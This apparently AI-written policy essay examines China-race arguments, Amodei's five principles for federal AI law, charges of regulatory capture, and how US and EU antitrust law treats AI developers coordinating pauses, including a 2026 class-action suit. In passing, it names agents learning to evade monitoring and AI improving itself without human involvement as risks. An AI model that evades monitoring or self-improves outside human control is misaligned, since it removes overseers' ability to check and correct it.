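Supporters of light regulation often argue that the United States must beat China, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. The head of a technology trade group defended the ten-year moratorium as important in the race against China, and advertisements for it made the same case. Senator Ted Cruz used the argument against European-style rules. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI also applied it to copyright, arguing that if only Chinese developers could train freely on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over".

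Companies also cite competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States should stay ahead by denying China chips. Nvidia says the United States should allow their sale so that Chinese developers keep depending on American technology. Each company's position suits its business, so citing competition with China can't settle which policy is right.

Arbel and Tokson object that this race has no finish line, because each side can keep improving its systems. They also argue that moving faster often helps competitors catch up. For example, OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but releasing the model in September 2024 proved that they worked, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. A race gives companies an excuse to neglect safety, and when one side speeds up, the other concludes that it must hurry too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that advocates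 of racing neglect the alternatives.

A few countries and companies have led in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, as Arbel and Tokson concede, though they think AI knowledge spreads more easily. AI that improves itself could also make a short lead decisive, but they doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, competition with China is a serious reason against slowing down unilaterally. It is a weaker reason against safety rules that delay a release by days or weeks, unless China is that close behind.

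Amodei accepts part of the argument. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes him as saying the United States can "get the best of both worlds" by combining domestic rules with strict export controls. He would also stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres and from copying American models. If those controls work, American companies can slow down without losing their lead, but if Chinese companies evade them, his plan mainly slows the companies that obey American law.

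### Amodei's principles and the charge of capture

In Amodei's November essay, he sets out five principles for a federal law, which go much further than SB 53:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test every frontier model, and the government can block its release or its internal training and use.
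3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a new model may help to improve later ones, prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law also limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The voluntary White House Accord covers some of these issues, but only for the companies that signed it. Stanton reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto any AI law they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

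Regulatory capture can benefit a single company as well as a whole industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this charge against Amodei's first essay. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic because the government would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has. He also doubts that evaluators who sit in a company's offices and hope to work there will stay independent. Bank supervisors can do a similar job, he argues, because they have legal backing.

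Critics have also accused Anthropic of asking for too little. In January, Transformer called its policy proposals timid compared with its warnings, and said the company had watered down bills in the past. The two complaints are compatible, because a weak law that Anthropic already satisfies would place almost no burden on it. But Anthropic has since asked for more. In June, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block the deployment of dangerous models. By November, he wanted the government to be able to stop their training too. He also asked for a law instead of relying on companies to supervise themselves, which answered part of Karpf's objection.

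A rule can benefit both its sponsor and the public. In 1986, the chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits on them. It expected to do well in the market for substitutes. The treaty that followed, the Montreal Protocol, still worked, and the ozone layer is recovering. A law therefore isn't necessarily bad just because Anthropic would profit from it.

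A sponsor's willingness to accept rules that burden it more than its rivals is better evidence of its motives. Embedded evaluators and waiting periods would burden Anthropic relatively little because it has already begun to adopt them, though the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei suggests would be a far greater burden than its own 14 days. Giving the government power to block training would be riskier for Anthropic than for most competitors because that government has already punished the company once. That risk counts against the idea that Anthropic only wants to burden its rivals, even though Amodei also asks for protection against arbitrary decisions.

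The effect of a speed limit depends on how Congress writes it. If it covered only models more capable than any before, it would mainly restrict the leader and let others catch up, so a leader that supported it would be giving up some of its advantage. If it slowed everyone by the same proportion, it would help the leader keep its position.

A company that wants safer AI should keep supporting a bill after lawmakers exempt small firms or add penalties that the company would rather avoid, while one that wants an advantage over rivals should lose interest. Anthropic supported SB 53 even though the bill spares small companies its heavier duties, which suggests that it wanted safer AI. Its response to SB 1047 fits that motive less well, because it asked for weaker enforcement before it would say anything favourable, although it may have believed that the original version would work badly.

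Once a law is in force, researchers could study whether small developers leave the market and whether companies become more careful, as Johnson and his colleagues did for suppliers under the privacy law. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and covers few companies, so it can't yet provide much of this evidence.

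## How much cooperation does competition law allow?

Until a law limits every developer, companies can slow down together only by coordinating. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, treats an agreement among competitors to supply less as one of the most serious offences.

The prisoner's dilemma applies to two petrol stations as well as to two AI developers. Both stations earn more if both keep their prices high than if both cut them, but each earns the most by cutting its prices alone. Stations can keep prices high, and developers can stay careful, because each side soon sees what the other is doing and can retaliate.

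In 1992, the US Justice Department sued eight airlines that shared a database of fares. It alleged that an airline would post a price rise with a future start date, wait to see whether the others posted it too, and withdraw it if they didn't. The airlines settled and gave up most such announcements. A shared schedule of training runs could hold AI companies to a slower pace in much the same way. Slower development would delay better products, but unlike higher fares, it might also protect customers and everyone else from a disaster.

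### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own judgement doesn't violate it, even if its rivals do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. One chief executive had said publicly that competing there might bring in "a quick dollar" but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court still dismissed the case, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. A complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct alone is not enough.

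Courts therefore look for further evidence of an agreement, such as conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. This is a problem for developers in a stag hunt, where each benefits from being careful only if the other is careful too. A long delay that convinces a rival of a developer's good intentions may also help persuade a judge that the two had an agreement.

If competitors have agreed, a court decides how closely to examine the agreement. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. But they normally condemn price-fixing and limits on output "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output.

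Safety may be no defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and only Congress could make an exception.

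Companies may exchange some information, but a court can treat an exchange as evidence of an agreement or as a restraint of trade in itself. The risk is highest when a few competitors privately share their current or future plans. Developers would need this kind of information to monitor a slowdown, such as when each rival will start its next training run.

Public statements can also lead to antitrust action. In 2004, the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that the company would stop undercutting its rival's prices to win the rival's customers, but would resume the price war if the rival pursued Valassis's customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, called this an invitation to collude. Valassis settled in 2006, although the FTC did not allege that the rival had accepted.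 The FTC can challenge an unaccepted invitation under its own statute, whereas section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement.

Joint lobbying has much stronger protection. In 1961, the Supreme Court allowed railways to campaign together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, whatever their motive. A 1965 case confirmed that this protection, now called the Noerr–Pennington doctrine after the two cases, covers lobbying government officials. AI developers may therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development, but the doctrine doesn't cover a private agreement to slow down in the meantime. In 1990, the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together refused court-appointed work until the city paid them more. Companies that jointly stopped training to put pressure on Congress could be breaking competition law in the same way.

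### The September 2026 suit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

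The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed on September 12 to slow down, when the other three companies' leaders publicly backed Amodei's essay. They also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). They argue that subscriptions will be worth less if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the case as a defence of safety, arguing that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

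The companies had not commented by the day after the filing, and news outlets don't seem to have reported a response from them in court or a ruling since.

The companies can argue that the complaint fails the *Twombly* test. The attack on Hugging Face gave each company its own reason to worry, none of the endorsements included a limit or a date, and much of Amodei's plan called for government action. The plaintiffs can reply that the telephone companies in *Twombly* merely behaved alike, whereas these executives publicly accepted a competitor's proposal.

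An older case helps the plaintiffs. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to make rival cinemas charge higher prices. The government had no proof that the distributors had discussed this with each other, but the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each knew the others had the same proposal and they went along with it. The distributors had changed their contracts, though, whereas the AI executives had only posted messages.

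The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that development slowed because of an agreement. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, before the alleged agreement, which suggests it acted independently unless the plaintiffs can prove the earlier coordination. Anthropic's pretraining delay came two months after the essay, and Anthropic presented it as its own decision. Subscribers must also show they lost something, which is hard while the companies keep releasing better models.

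### Four acts

A developer that tells its rivals about a security vulnerability runs little legal risk. Sharing the information doesn't limit what anyone can sell, and it helps every company protect its customers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct legitimate sharing about cyber threats. Congress added an explicit exemption the next year.

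The main argument against relying on that exemption is that it covers conventional cybersecurity and may not cover a warning that a certain prompt makes models help with biological weapons, or that agents have learned to evade monitoring. A detailed warning can also reveal what a rival plans to release. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security concedes that rivalry may also keep companies from working together.

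Adopting a common safety test also carries fairly little legal risk if each company decides for itself what to do with the results. A common test helps customers compare products, which helps competition. A federal statute guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research and standards work under the rule of reason, and it limits damages if the participants notify the government. The legal risk grows if companies agree not to release any model that fails, because that agreement limits output. Large companies might also choose a test that small competitors can't afford. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may prevent joint testing of unreleased models. Companies' wish to protect trade secrets could have the same effect.

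The legal risk of publicly endorsing a rival's call to slow down depends on the wording. An executive who says the government should limit training is expressing a political opinion. An offer such as "We will wait 60 days before using new models for research if you will" is closer to the Valassis statement. Anthropic has come close to this by saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, but it can argue that it was describing a policy problem and not proposing terms. The September endorsements committed nobody to anything specific, which made them weak signals but helps the companies in court.

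Agreeing to limit training is the legally riskiest of the four acts, because it restricts the development of products that the companies would otherwise compete to sell. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pauses.

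| Arrangement | What a company commits to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Nothing | Low |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Obeying the auditor | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| All sign one agreement | Pausing when the agreement requires it | High, with a danger of per se condemnation |

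Companies could defend a joint limit by arguing that AI is unlike engineering because it could cause a catastrophe that would mostly harm people outside the market. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason. Companies could also argue that a limit on training leaves them free to compete on price and service. A plaintiff could respond by citing the engineers' case and pointing out that a joint limit also saves the companies money they would otherwise spend on competing.

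Felstead observes that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. Careful design therefore doesn't remove the legal difficulty. Joint penalties add another risk, because competitors that together refuse to deal with a careless rival may be running an illegal boycott, even though one company can usually refuse on its own.

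### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies and "concerted practices", where companies knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. The EU's highest court ruled in 2009 that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a concerted practice. The article's examples of forbidden conduct include limiting technical development, which a cap on training AI models would do. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

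EU law gives companies more room to defend such an agreement. They can justify it if it improves products or technical progress, customers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. An American court that applies the per se rule doesn't consider such a defence. Since 2023, the Commission's guidelines have let companies count some wider benefits of sustainability agreements, provided that customers are among those who benefit. A lower risk of an AI disaster might meet that condition, but companies would have to prove the benefit and show that a milder restriction wouldn't achieve it.

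### Ways through

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. ProMarket suggests using review letters to stop the coalition around Claude Mythos from becoming a front for a cartel. But Just Security notes that reviews often take months and don't protect companies from private plaintiffs or state law. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and later asked for comments on a possible replacement. CEI, a free-market policy group, has urged them to cover AI safety in any replacement.

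Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance or review letters. One objected that agencies shouldn't weigh safety against lost competition, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and officials might then start weighing other political goals too. Another thought a standard-setting body could address safety concerns under current law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

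Companies have also abused standards bodies to block competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, and the proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the doctrine shielding lobbying from antitrust law didn't protect them, even though many local governments copied the association's code into law.

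An exemption would give companies more certainty. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit training and release if they first notified the Justice Department. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce these risks, so it could lose its protection if it also wanted to save money. The department could still stop an agreement by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

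The bill would allow most of what joint restraint requires. Companies could observe each other and agree on limits, and any of them could resume training if another cheated. But the information-sharing exemption excludes boycotts, and the bill does not clearly protect companies that jointly punish a company that cheats in some other way.

A Just Security article, whose authors helped develop the proposal, gives two cases where the bill would matter. If several companies have similar models, restricting access to one does little to prevent distillation, because a copier can use another. Companies may also want to give the government more than 30 days to test a model, but each may fear falling behind competitors if it waits alone. In both cases, the companies would need to coordinate a delay, which section 1 may forbid.

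The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

Critics mainly fear that an exemption would shelter the leading companies from competition. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according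 to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a developer that sincerely wants its rivals to slow down has reason to ask for both, since either might slow them down.

An exemption would protect the leaders from competition more under some agreements than others. A safety standard designed by the leaders could keep small developers out of the market if customers came to demand it. Even an agreement that didn't keep small developers out would let the leaders save money by competing less, at their customers' expense.

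Government-imposed rules avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Informal government approval does not give the same protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of raising petrol prices had no immunity even if federal officials had known of their scheme and encouraged it. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would therefore not protect the companies if they added a private limit on training. The accord carries less risk because it covers audits and internal controls, not how fast companies develop AI.
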